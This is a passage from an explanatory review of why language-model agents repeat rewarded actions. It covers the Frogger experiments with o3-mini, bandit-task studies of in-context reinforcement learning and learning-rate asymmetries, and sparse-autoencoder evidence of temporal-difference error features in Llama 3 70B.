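# Why language-model agents repeat actions that were rewarded

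## How a reward in the prompt can affect the next action

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose a series of actions. The program describes a situation in text, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and describes the result. The description often includes a score, or reward, for the last action. Researchers running these agents in games have found that a model may repeat an action that scored well even when a different action would now be better.

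For example, in the Atari game Frogger, the player moves a frog up the screen, across five lanes of traffic and then a river, and each move up earns one point. Suppose a model has just moved the frog up and received its point, and a car now blocks the lane above. The model moves up again and loses a life, although waiting a step would have taken only a little time.

*Frog Soup* (Li, Hao and Fulop, 2025) prints the reasons that o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, gave for moves of this sort in Frogger. The model lost one of its lives in the river section on a move up, which it justified by writing that "the previous UP move yielded a positive reward". In the same reply it considered moving right, to a safer position on a log, and rejected the idea. But it also wrote that up was the most direct way to the goal, which is true in Frogger with or without a reward. So even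 though the reply cites the reward, it is unclear how much the reward affected the choice.

### The agent loop

At every step, the Frogger program sends o3-mini a new prompt. One line gives the step number, the last action, the reward for that action, and the position and size of every object on the screen. For example, the frog might be at (79, 171), with cars one lane up at height 161. The instructions that follow require the model to return a description of the game, its reasoning and one action, which can be moving up, down, left or right, or doing nothing. The program executes the action and sends the next prompt.

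The state is the situation at one step, here the positions of the frog, cars, logs and turtles. The history is the record of earlier states and actions, with or without their rewards. The model has no other memory of the game, so whatever the program leaves out of the prompt cannot affect the next move. Li and colleagues supplied only the latest line, three earlier steps, or all earlier steps, and in each case they either showed or hid the rewards. This comparison matters because a model given a history with rewards could repeat an action because of the score beside it or because the action appears there many times.

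### Reward in training and reward in the prompt

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards during training. The agent tries actions, its environment returns a numerical reward for each, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's network (the numerical parameters that determine its output) so that actions with high rewards become more probable. The adjustment is lasting, so it affects what the network does in every later game.

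A reward of 1.0 in a Frogger prompt is a few characters of text. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its influence ends when the program drops the line that contains it. The sample prompt that Li and colleagues print asks for the best action "to beat the game" and doesn't tell the model to maximise reward. If the reward changes the next action, it does so because earlier training has left the model disposed to respond to such text in some way, and experiments are needed to find out how.

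A network with fixed weights can learn from rewards that arrive as input. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, one that carries an internal state from step to step, on 20,000 short gambling tasks. In each task, the network played 100 rounds with a new pair of slot machines whose chances of paying out were unknown. A training algorithm used the reward to adjust the weights, and the network also received the reward as an input on the next round, together with its own last action. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new pairs of machines. It still learned which machine was better as it played. Its regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the better machine, was lower than that of two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than that of the mathematically optimal strategy.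 This result is an average over the five best of 100 training configurations, so it shows what the method can do when it goes well. When the researchers removed only the reward input, the network did no better than chance.

In-context reinforcement learning means improving one's choices from rewards in the input, without further training. Wang and colleagues had trained their network to do this. A language model has instead learned mainly to predict text, and o3-mini had further reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and code. A language model might have acquired a procedure for learning from rewards during its training, or only a habit of continuing patterns, or some of each. Removing the rewards is also a less decisive test in Frogger than in the gambling task, because a model without scores can still use the positions of the cars and whatever it knows about the game to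 play well above chance.

### Reward, repetition and choice

Psychologists distinguished the effect of reward from the effect of repetition long before language models existed. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) proposed two laws of learning. Under his law of effect, a response that brings satisfaction in a situation becomes more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely when the situation recurs, while discomfort weakens the connection. A cat that gets out of a box and reaches food by turning a button will turn the button sooner next time. Under his law of exercise, a response grows stronger in proportion to how often the animal has made it, whether or not it brings satisfaction. Thorndike thought a neutral response made often might become more firmly connected with a situation than a satisfying one made rarely.

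The law of effect applies when the same situation recurs, but in the opening case the situation has changed: the lane was clear before and now has a car in it. Thorndike had a further principle for such cases, which he called assimilation or analogy. A situation with no response of its own may evoke the response that belongs to a similar one. An agent in Frogger can hardly avoid relying on something like this, because the cars and logs are seldom in the same places twice, and its past experience is useful only if some of it carries over to new states. If there is a fault, it is that the agent treats two states as alike when they differ in the one respect that decides whether the frog survives.

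The standard task for studying choice from rewards is the bandit task, which has no changing states. A player chooses repeatedly among a few options whose average payouts are unknown, as if choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The greedy action is the one with the best rewards so far among those already tried. Taking it is called exploitation, and trying another option to learn its payout is called exploration. A player who only exploits may settle on a poor machine because a better one paid badly on its first pull, while one who keeps exploring loses reward on machines already known to be bad. How much exploration is worthwhile depends partly on how many choices remain, since the player can't use information gained on the last pull.

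In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, a bandit task in text. The prompt described two slot machines, and each choice and its payout were added as the game went on. In some games the prompt began with three results from one machine and one from the other. GPT-3 then strongly favoured the machine with more results, even when there was no reason to prefer it. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to training on next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just occurred in a text is likely to occur again. People also tend to repeat earlier choices regardless of reward, which is called perseveration, in many situations, though other considerations seem to override this tendency in this task. GPT-3 is a weak model by the standards of 2026 and had none of the reasoning training that o3-mini received, so the size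 of its bias is little guide to how later systems behave. The result does show that a language model can repeat a choice without a reward to justify it.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why the two causes are hard to tell apart. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out the usual equations. The player keeps an estimate Q of what each option is worth, starting from zero, and after each reward r updates the estimate for the option just chosen:

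Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the reward and the estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. With α = 0.3, a first reward of 1 raises Q from 0 to 0.3. A second raises it by 0.3 × 0.7, to 0.51, and a third by 0.3 × 0.49, to 0.657. Each reward adds less than the one before because the surprise shrinks as the estimate approaches 1.

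A second equation, the softmax rule, turns estimates into choices. In the version here it also includes a bonus b for whichever option the player chose last, regardless of what that choice earned:

P(option) = exp(βQ + b·L) / the sum of the same expression over all options

L is 1 for the last option chosen and 0 for the others. The inverse temperature β sets how strictly choices follow the estimates. At β = 0 the estimates have no influence, and at very high β the player nearly always takes the option with the higher estimate. If one option has Q = 0.657 after its three rewards and the other is still at 0, the chance of repeating the rewarded option is about 0.88 with β = 3 and no bonus. A bonus of b = 1 raises it to about 0.95.

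An observer who sees only that the player repeats itself 88 per cent of the time cannot tell why, because a player that ignores reward (β = 0) and has a bonus of 1.97 repeats itself equally often. Wilson and Collins also describe a more gradual form of repetition, the choice kernel, which tracks how often the player has recently chosen each option. It is updated in the same way as Q, except that a 1 for the chosen option replaces the reward, and the values for the options not chosen are also updated, shrinking towards 0. If the player chooses the same option from the start and every choice earns a reward of 1, the two equations produce identical values at equal learning rates, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

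The rules give different results when a choice goes unrewarded. They also differ when the player switches options, because only the choice kernel then lowers the number it assigns to the option the player left. The table compares four rules when a player picks the same option four times and is rewarded every time but the last. Its settings are illustrative and make the rules agree after the third choice. The last row is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a rewarded choice and abandons an unrewarded one, with some random error.

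| Rule | Chance of repeating after three rewards | After a fourth choice that earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Value update (α = 0.3, β = 3) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Fixed bonus for the last choice (b = 1.97) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Choice kernel (rate 0.3, inverse temperature 3) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (24% random choices) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

An experimenter can identify win-stay, lose-shift at once, but would need many unrewarded choices to distinguish the other three, because their predictions remain similar. A player can also combine them, and Wilson and Collins include a model with both a value update and a choice kernel. Researchers still treat these as competing explanations of human choices. *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, a 2025 study, compared the value update, the choice kernel, their combination and win-stay, lose-shift as accounts of its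 participants' choices.

The example's Q depends only on the action, which is not enough for Frogger. "Up" would have the same value wherever the frog stands, and a player using that value would walk into the car. Giving each action a separate value in each state fixes this in principle, but it requires experience of every state. Both methods are model-free, meaning that they choose by the stored value of past actions. A player can instead use model-based control, which looks ahead to work out where each action leads now. Binz and Schulz call model-free control more habitual and model-based control more deliberate, and a two-step task from psychology can distinguish them. A model-based player can avoid this collision without having had an earlier one, because the positions in the prompt already show that the square above is occupied.

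### Four explanations

Four explanations of the repeated move are on offer, and more than one may be true of the same model.

If the agent learns values, the model uses the rewards in its prompt roughly as the update rule does, and it prefers "up" because that action has the highest learned value. This preference should then depend on the size of the rewards and weaken if "up" is no longer rewarded.

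If the agent is copying, the rewards don't affect its choice. It picks "up" because "up" appears most often in the history. This tendency to choose the most frequent action is called frequency bias, and it should persist when the experimenter hides the rewards or attaches them to something else.

Repetition may also be sensible exploitation. Moving up earns points in Frogger and is the only way to reach the far side, so a good player does it often, and even a sound policy under uncertainty may lead to occasional collisions. This defence is strongest while the rewards are stable, and weakens if a model keeps repeating an action after clear evidence that it is no longer a good choice.

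The remaining explanation is that the model reads the state correctly but chooses an action that doesn't fit it. The model may even write that a car is in the way and then choose "up". To support this explanation, a researcher has to show that the model had read the state correctly when it chose, because a model that misjudges the gap between two cars will also move up.

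## The Frogger experiment that reported the behaviour

In a paper released in May 2025, Li and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether a reasoning model could play an Atari game without training on it, and whether records of its play could speed up the training of a smaller network. While trying to explain why some versions of their prompt scored worse than others, they inferred from the scores and the models' written reasons that the models were repeating rewarded actions. They don't report how often a model repeated a move after earning a point, so the evidence for the behaviour is indirect.

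The researchers first gave pictures of the screen to GPT-4o and to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The models could tell that there was a gap in the next lane but misjudged its size and moved up into cars. The researchers then replaced the pictures with a list of object coordinates, which a program called OCAtari extracts from the game, and switched to o3-mini because models without reasoning training had trouble with coordinates.

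The list leaves out several things a human player can see, including the border between road and river, the home bays at the top, the lives and time left, and the score. The researchers also mention, late in the paper, that objects in the frog's own lane disappear from the list. A car the model cannot see may therefore hit a frog standing in traffic, so staying in a lane is more dangerous than it appears from the prompt.

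### Eighteen settings

The researchers tested 18 settings, combining three lengths of history (0, 3 or all past steps), hidden or shown rewards, and low, medium or high reasoning effort. Even with 0 past steps, the prompt includes the last action, so the model always has one action it could copy.

The score is the total reward over five lives. Besides the point for each jump forward, Arcade History's *Frogger [Model PB5300]* lists 5 points for getting a frog home and larger bonuses for filling all five bays, carrying a lady frog home and eating a fly. On the road, only a move up can earn points. A frog that goes straight up has 11 points when it reaches the last lane of the river. Random play scored about 8 to 10 points in a whole game for Li and colleagues, and a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning agent that learns from scratch, averaged about 15 after 5,000 games.

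The table gives the o3-mini scores stated in the paper's text. A dash marks a score that appears only as a line on a graph.

| Past steps | Rewards | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hidden | – | 32 | 22 |
| 0 | Shown | – (lower than with rewards hidden) | – | 45 |
| 3 | Hidden | 13 | 29 | 15 |
| 3 | Shown | – | – | 35 |
| All | Hidden | – | – | slightly above 20 |
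| All | Shown | – | – | 20 |

At high effort, showing the rewards doubled the score with 0 past steps in the prompt, more than doubled it with three, and slightly lowered it with the whole history. At low effort with 0 past steps, showing the rewards also lowered the score. The claim that rewards make the model repeat itself comes from this low-effort result. The researchers write that the reward biased the model towards "suboptimal and risky previous actions that earned a positive reward", and that the bias weakened when they added three past steps.

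The high-effort gains look smaller beside the medium-effort scores. With rewards hidden, o3-mini scored 32 and 29 at medium effort, compared with 22 and 15 at high effort. The best game with rewards therefore beat the best game without them by 13 points, rather than the 23 points found by comparing only high-effort games. The scores with three past steps are also odd, at 13 for low effort, 29 for medium and 15 for high. Luck is a simpler explanation for this pattern than too much thinking hurting the model's play.

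### One game per setting

The researchers seem to have run each setting once. For the best setting, the points they list for each life (9, 11, 10, 8 and 7) add up to the reported total of 45. The same is true of the three other games for which they give points by life. The paper has no error bars and mentions no repeated runs. The first author's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists the released game records as a dataset of 21 rows, which would fit one row for each of the 18 settings and three additional games.

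Luck could explain some of these differences. In the three additional games, the points earned in a life had a standard deviation of about 3. If lives are independent, the standard deviation is about 3 × √5, or roughly 7 points, for a total of five lives, and about 9 or 10 points for the difference between two such totals. The high-effort rises of 23 and 20 points are a little over twice that and go in the same direction, so luck alone probably doesn't explain them, though they are the largest differences the paper reports among nine comparisons of hidden and shown rewards. Luck could produce the jump from 13 to 29 and back to 15, and differences of a point or two are uninformative. The low-effort drop would have to be about as large as the high-effort rises to be convincing by itself, but the paper gives no number for it.

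The link between effort and score is similarly weak. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.355 between a game's score and the amount of text the model generated. If each setting contributed one data point, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

Some versions of the game software add a further source of luck called "sticky actions", where the program sometimes ignores the player's new choice and repeats the previous action. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Atari environments, version 4 of Frogger removed this feature and version 5 restored it. The Frogger paper discusses sticky actions but doesn't say which version the language models played. If the feature was on, the frog may sometimes have gone up twice when the model had chosen to go up only once. A researcher measuring repetition would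 therefore have to count the actions the model chose rather than the frog's movements.

### The reasons the models wrote

The paper's supplement includes several replies in which a model justifies moving up by citing an earlier reward. Two are from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was playing from pictures. In one, Claude says that the aim in games like this is to cross from bottom to top, and that moving sideways would keep the character among the cars. It then adds that UP earned 1.0 on the previous step, so "continuing in that direction seems to be the correct strategy". In the other, Claude, given an enlarged picture, reports a gap in the traffic directly above before giving much the same reason.

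The paper presents both replies as examples of poor spatial judgement. Claude does have trouble with the picture, describing the frog as a small purple object in one reply and a small green character in the other. So although Claude mentions the reward, misreading the screen is enough to explain the collision.

The supplement prints o3-mini's reply before each of its five deaths in the 45-point game. The model chose UP in four of them. In three of those four, it cites the reward for an earlier move up, always together with another reason, such as a log in a good position ahead. On its last life, it moved up to bring the frog closer to its target and did not mention reward. On the fourth life, it noticed that no log would be under the frog if it jumped, moved left instead, and died anyway.

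These replies show that high effort did not remove this kind of justification. But they come from the best-scoring game in the study and are a biased sample, because the supplement selects moves that ended a life. The model must have made about 40 successful jumps in that game. If its replies before those jumps cite the last reward equally often, then moves justified this way are no more likely to be mistakes than other moves. It should be possible to check this in the released records, which the researchers say contain the full games for every setting.

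The replies are also separate from the model's reasoning. Before the fatal move of its third life, o3-mini produced 14,272 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, which the paper doesn't include, and then a 321-token reply. The reason given in the reply may accurately summarize what led to the move, or it may be a plausible justification for a move the model chose for other reasons.

One of the printed examples should not be used as evidence. The supplement gives a sample prompt for low effort, 0 past steps and rewards shown, in which the step number is 55, the frog is at its starting position, and the last action was to do nothing, for a reward of 0. The response printed beneath it describes step 58, with the frog two lanes up, and says that its recent upward moves have earned rewards, so it can't be an answer to that prompt. The same response appears word for word under the sample prompt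 for a different game at high effort, and it doesn't match that prompt either. This is probably an editing mistake, but the response is the clearest low-effort example of the behaviour in the paper. Without it, the supplement has no low-effort reply from o3-mini to support the claim about low effort.

### The bias with rewards hidden

Li and colleagues thought that o3-mini also favoured moving up when the prompt contained no rewards. They interpreted its replies as showing that even the high-effort model preferred risky moves up because it had made them often before. Other researchers have measured this frequency bias more directly in bandit tasks. As support, Li and colleagues point out that with rewards hidden, o3-mini did best with 0 past steps at every level of effort. They suggest that a longer history adds noise and gives the model more past actions to imitate.

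The example they cite for this is the mismatched response. Even if it had matched its prompt, it would have been the wrong kind of example, because that setting has no past steps and shows the reward. If a longer history leads to more harmful copying, the model should score lowest with the full history. But at high effort with rewards hidden, it scored 15 with three past steps and slightly above 20 with all of them. The model played only one game in each setting, so these scores can't confirm the idea or rule it out.

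A better example comes from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, which scored 17 in one game with three past steps and rewards hidden. On its third life it justified a fatal move up partly by saying that "previous UP actions have been successful". It couldn't see its rewards, so it must have judged success from the frog's position or assumed it. This is close to what o3-mini wrote about its rewards, which suggests that a model might still give this sort of reason with rewards hidden, but write "successful" instead of "rewarded".

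### Asking the model to explore

All the o3-mini games so far used a prompt that asks for the best action at every step. To test whether a model told to explore would play differently, the researchers told o3-mini that it was a curious gamer whose goal was to explore the environment. They used the setting with high effort and all past steps and rewards shown. It scored 21, against 20 with the original prompt. The new prompt also dropped an instruction to consider every possible action and why it is or isn't the best, so two things changed at once.

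Every life in the exploration game ended on a move up, and the model cited earlier rewards in all five of the final replies. On the third life it wrote "I have been rewarded for moving upward", and added that it was curious about the upper lanes. This is the most consistent set of examples in the paper. However, the moves are hard to call a failure to explore, because the frog had seen less of the upper lanes than of any other part of the game.

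Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of analysing long sequences of actions. They say the model kept taking risky actions "despite past exploration showing them as undesirable". But the history may not have shown this clearly. Arcade History's scoring list has no penalty for losing a frog, and the prompt doesn't give the number of lives.

The points earned in single lives suggest that the game awards a point even for a fatal jump. On the last life of the 45-point game, the frog jumped towards the river from the riverbank, six rows above its starting place, and that life earned 7 points. In another game, the frog died jumping from its starting row into the first lane of traffic, and that life earned 1 point. In both cases the fatal jump earned a point, unless the frog had earlier stepped back and climbed again.

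If so, a fatal move up could have the same reward in the history as a safe one, and the only sign of the death would be the frog's return to its starting position. An agent that used the update rule in the worked example to estimate the value of "up" from these rewards would raise its estimate after each death. It would be learning correctly from the rewards, but they would not include a penalty for dying. To do better, the model would have to notice that the frog was back at the start and work out that it had died, which is a different skill from learning from reward.

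### Giving the model advice from an earlier game

In the last of these trials, the researchers gave o3-mini the record of the 45-point game, with its states, actions and rewards, and asked for observations and specific advice. When they added the advice to the prompt and had the model play again in the same setting, its score fell from 45 to 21.

Most of the advice was sensible, such as checking the frog's horizontal alignment before moving up, waiting if a car was about to enter the gap, and avoiding sideways moves that didn't help with alignment. But it omitted the fact that the prompt doesn't list objects in the frog's own lane. Following the advice, the model spent more time lining the frog up with the next lane. The researchers report that the frog repeatedly hit cars in its own lane, and fell into the river.

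This game is evidence against the idea that a model simply repeats whatever it was last rewarded for. Three of the five lives ended on a move to the left or right, and in two of those the model mentioned the reward for moving up but chose not to move up. On the second life, for example, it wrote that "moving UP has yielded a positive reward so far", but that moving up without better alignment would be risky. On the third life it cited the last reward as a reason to move up again, and lost the life. So the model could take the reward into account and still choose something else, at least when its prompt advised it to. It also did worse in this game than when it had moved up more readily.

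### Whether the reward caused the repetition

The low-effort comparison with 0 past steps remains the best evidence in the study that rewards cause repetition. Both versions of that prompt show the last action, so a tendency to copy it should affect both, but only one version shows the reward. If the score reliably falls when the reward is shown, copying alone can't explain the drop, and the reward must be changing the model's choices somehow.

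But a fall in the score doesn't show which choices changed. A model can lose points in Frogger by moving up into a car, waiting in a lane until an unseen car arrives, or stepping sideways off a log. To support their interpretation, the researchers would need to show that, in states where moving up was a bad choice, o3-mini moved up more often after a rewarded move when it could see the reward than when it couldn't.

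The reward also gives the model information about the state. With 0 past steps, the prompt doesn't include the frog's previous position, but the model can infer from a reward of 1 beside UP that its last jump moved the frog up a row. A model with enough reasoning effort might use this to track its progress, which may be part of why rewards helped so much at high effort. This benefit wouldn't require the model to learn which action has the higher value.

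The effect of the model's knowledge of the game is even harder to separate from the effect of reward. The printed prompts don't name Frogger, but o3-mini recognised it, and on the first life of the exploration game it described moving up as the classic strategy in such games. UP is also the only action that earns points on the road, and it appears beside nearly every success in the history. Rewarding a different action would have separated these influences, but the researchers never did so.

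*PARL* (2025), a study of language models as reinforcement-learning agents, includes a suitable control in which the model receives its full history with random rewards in place of the real ones. If the model does about as well with random rewards as with true ones, it is probably relying on prior knowledge rather than learning from the rewards. In a Frogger version of this test, waiting or moving left would sometimes earn the point. A low-effort model that was following the reward should then begin to repeat those actions, while one that relied on prior knowledge of Frogger should keep moving up. The test would be less clear at high effort, because a model that recognises the game might ignore rewards that make no sense.

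## The view that the agent learns action values from the rewards it is shown

A language model that learns action values uses the rewards in its prompt much as the update rule in the worked example does. Bandit tasks test this better than Frogger does because the experimenter sets every machine's payout, and names like B and F don't indicate which machine is better.

Most of this work dates from 2024 and used models that answered without reasoning first, so the numbers may not hold for models in use in 2026.

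### Relative value

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B five bandit tasks adapted from experiments with people. One task had eight machines in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18; $21 and $24; $27 and $30; and $33 and $36. The model faced each pair 15 times in a mixed order, and after every choice the prompt added the payouts of both machines. The model then took a transfer test without further feedback, choosing between the machines in every possible pair, most of which it had never seen together.

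In training, the $18 machine nearly always paid more than its partner, and the $21 machine nearly always paid less than its partner. A player who has learned average payouts will pick the $21 machine when the transfer test pairs the two machines. A player who has learned only how each machine compares with its partner will pick the $18 machine and earn about $3 less. The two players look the same in training because both pick the better machine in each pair.

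Sixteen of the combinations set a machine that was the better of its pair (the pair-winner) against one that was the worse of its pair. The pair-winner paid less in six of these, so a perfect player would choose it 62.5 per cent of the time. The four models together chose it 72 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent when the prompt also stated how the two payouts compared in each round. At 93 per cent, even if the models made no mistakes in the ten combinations where the pair-winner paid more, they took the lower-paying machine about 80 per cent of the time in the other six.

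This was the largest effect in the study. The models favoured options that had been the better of their pair more than a perfect player would in two of the five tasks with the plain prompt, and in four with the comparisons added. Adding the comparisons raised the share of correct choices in training from 75 to 82 per cent but lowered it in the transfer test from 77 to 73. The models still scored well above chance in the transfer test, so they had also learned something about absolute payouts.

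To describe this mixture, Hayes and colleagues changed what goes into the update rule. In place of the reward itself, they used a weighted average:

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

Both values run from 0 to 1. The absolute value places a payout within the range of all payouts so far. The relative value does the same within the current round, so with two machines the higher payout gets 1 and the lower gets 0. The weight ω averaged 0.13 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with comparisons. Suppose payouts so far have run from $12 to $39. With ω = 0.26, a payout of $18 that beats $15 gets a value of 0.42, while a payout of $21 that loses to $24 gets 0.25. With ω = 0.13, the values are 0.32 and 0.29, so the lower payout still gets the higher value.

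The transfer test is good evidence for learned values. A model choosing between two machines it has never faced together can't be repeating an earlier choice between them, so it must be using something it learned about each machine separately. The size of the payouts also affects its choices, as the value account predicts. The mistake has a loose parallel in Frogger. When the lane is clear, moving up is better than waiting, and a model might carry that preference into a lane where it no longer holds.

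Gemma-7B, a small Google model trained only to predict text, also showed the bias, so training models to chat can't be the only cause. It chose pair-winners 61 per cent of the time with the plain prompt, about as often as a perfect player, but 91 per cent of the time with comparisons. The share of units in its last layer that tracked the difference in relative value rose from 3 per cent with the plain prompt to 72 per cent with comparisons, while the share tracking absolute value fell from 19 to 2 per cent.

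The bias also depends on how the model chooses. Hayes and colleagues found in an earlier study that it nearly disappeared when they told a model to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing. A reasoning model such as o3-mini may do this without being told, so it could be much less prone to the bias than these four models.

### Gains and losses

A value learner with a lower learning rate takes longer to give up an action that is no longer rewarded. In 2024, several researchers found that language models seemed to have a much lower learning rate for outcomes that were worse than expected than for those that were better.

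Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each. Every machine paid half a dollar with a fixed probability of either 25 or 75 per cent, and otherwise nothing. Claude made 96 visits in each of 50 runs and saw only the payout of the machine it chose. The researchers fitted the update rule to its choices, once with a single learning rate and once with separate rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. The version with separate rates fitted better, and its rates averaged 0.87 for better outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones.

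These rates imply a lot of repetition. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and every machine starts at an estimate of 0.5, one win raises a machine's estimate to about 0.94. It then takes six losses in a row to bring the estimate below 0.5, the estimate for an untried machine. If wins and losses had the same learning rate, a single loss after the win would bring it below 0.5, whatever the rate. Hayes and colleagues found a milder asymmetry, with rates of 0.48 for outcomes that supported the model's choice and 0.17 for outcomes that went against it. They point out that such rates make the fitted player tend to repeat its earlier choices.

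Schubert and colleagues then ran a version in which the prompt also gave the payout that Claude would have received from the other machine. Claude again learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones for the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad outcomes for the other machine. In both cases it gave more weight to evidence that its choice had been right. A model with one learning rate for evidence supporting the choice and another for evidence against it fitted better than a model with four separate rates.

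The asymmetry also depended on who had made the choice. In some blocks, Schubert and colleagues mixed Claude's own visits with visits where the prompt said someone else had played a machine and received a certain payout. Claude learned from these visits too, and it missed less reward when it had them. The researchers could describe what Claude learned from the other player's visits with a single learning rate, but they needed two for its own choices, 0.35 for better outcomes and 0.08 for worse ones.

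Unequal learning rates are not necessarily a flaw. Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to earn as much as possible in tasks of the same kind. These networks earned more than either Claude or people and showed all three patterns. The machines' chances of paying out never changed within a game, so a player who had found a good machine had little reason to leave it after one loss. The researchers did not determine whether language models keep the asymmetry in tasks where it does harm. Others have since fitted learning rates in tasks where the better option changes partway through.

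These estimates may mistake a tendency to repeat choices for a low learning rate from losses. A player who has one learning rate but likes to repeat its last choice will often stay with the same machine after a loss. A model with no term for repetition can fit this behavior only if the loss hardly lowers the machine's value, so the estimated learning rate for losses will be low. The models that Schubert and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues compared have no such term. A liking for repetition would also explain why the asymmetry vanished when someone else had chosen, since Claude then had no choice of its own to repeat. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process might produce the pattern, though they note that experiments with people have not yet supported the alternatives.

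*Profiling the Irrational Agent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined how well models keep refusing requests over many turns. The analysis included a term for repetition and still produced estimated learning rates of 0.74 for gains and 0.18 for losses, which makes it less likely that repetition accounts for the whole asymmetry. The models tested included newer ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2. But refusing a request is very different from choosing a slot machine, and the researchers treat their fitted numbers as summaries of behaviour.

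The asymmetry may matter less in Frogger than these numbers suggest. It makes a player slow to give up an action that has begun to earn less reward than expected, but moving up rarely does, because the game seems to award the point even for a fatal jump. A learner with equal learning rates would value moving up almost as highly.

### Prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B

If a fitted value model matches a language model's choices, those choices resemble a value learner's, but this doesn't show that the language model computes values. A person playing slot machines has to keep a running impression of each machine between pulls, whereas a language model has the whole history in its context at every step. It could average the payouts afresh each time or follow the most recent win, and an update rule with the right settings might fit either strategy quite well. Because behaviour alone may not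 reveal whether the language model computes values, some researchers have looked at its internal activity.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. They looked for the temporal-difference error, the quantity at the centre of many reinforcement-learning algorithms. It extends the surprise in the worked example to tasks where an action also leads somewhere:

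δ = r + γ × max Q(next state, a) − Q(current state, action)

The middle term is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose going left has an estimated value of 0.5. It earns nothing but leads to a room where the best action has an estimated value of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the estimate for going left rises even though the step earned no reward. Over many games, these updates pass value back from a reward to the steps that led to it.

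Llama played a game in which it went left or right into one of two rooms, for no reward, and then left or right again for a reward that depended on both choices. Each run had 30 rounds, and the program made random choices in the first seven to give Llama some experience. Llama did much better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance. A model that learns from temporal-difference errors fitted Llama's choices better than one that uses only the immediate reward.

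The researchers also tried a model in which Llama repeated whatever it had done most often in each room, and this fitted worse than chance. Their repetition model was probably rigid, since one with an adjustable strength could always match chance with the strength set to zero. Its poor fit therefore counts against the idea that Llama only repeated itself, but not against the idea that Llama learned values and also had some tendency to repeat. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to their value model.

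Llama holds 8,192 numbers for each token, and each of its 80 layers revises them. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person can name, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild these numbers from a set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero at any given moment. This sparsity makes each feature more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing.

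Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every layer and compared its features with the errors of their fitted value learner. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Its activation jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or landed in an unexpected room. The correlation accounts for about a third of the variation, and the researchers had many features to choose from, so by itself the match is only suggestive.

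The interventions are stronger evidence. While Llama was playing, the researchers replaced its activity in layer 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set only the error feature to zero. Llama then earned less and chose less like a value learner. When they instead zeroed the feature in that layer that had the lowest correlation with the error, Llama's choices fitted the value learner as well as before, so the reconstruction alone didn't cause the worse fit. When they held the error feature at a large negative value, features in later layers tracked action values and errors less closely. So Llama uses this feature when it chooses, and later layers depend on it for something like action values.

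The interventions don't show that Llama carries out the whole update rule. The researchers have not worked out how the model computes the error or how it turns the error into a new estimate. A better control would have used a feature that was equally active but unrelated to the error, since zeroing a feature that is seldom active rarely changes anything.

Two further tasks help to show what the error signal is. In one, Llama read the moves of simulated reinforcement learners crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. Its predictions were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones but kept the moves the same, so it was using the rewards. Zeroing four features that tracked the error made its predictions much worse, while zeroing unrelated features had little effect. In the other task, which had no rewards, Llama read a long random walk through a network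 of linked items. Zeroing an error feature lowered its accuracy at predicting the next item from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Llama may therefore have a general way of correcting its predictions, which it also applies to rewards when the prompt contains them.

This evidence supports value learning more than it explains the Frogger mistake. A learner that uses temporal-difference errors and keeps separate values for separate states should learn to value waiting whenever waiting leads to a safe crossing and more points.

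### Failed attempts in the prompt

If a model learns action values, a record of its failures should help it, because each failure lowers its estimate of an action that doesn't work. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* that such a record can instead hurt the model's performance.

Their tasks are contextual bandits, in which every round presents a new state. In Banking77, the state is a customer's message to a bank, such as a complaint about a declined transfer, and the action is to name the customer's purpose. The model never sees a list of the 77 possible answers. After each answer, the prompt records whether it was right. The researchers ran this for 10,000 messages and tested the model on separate messages along the way.

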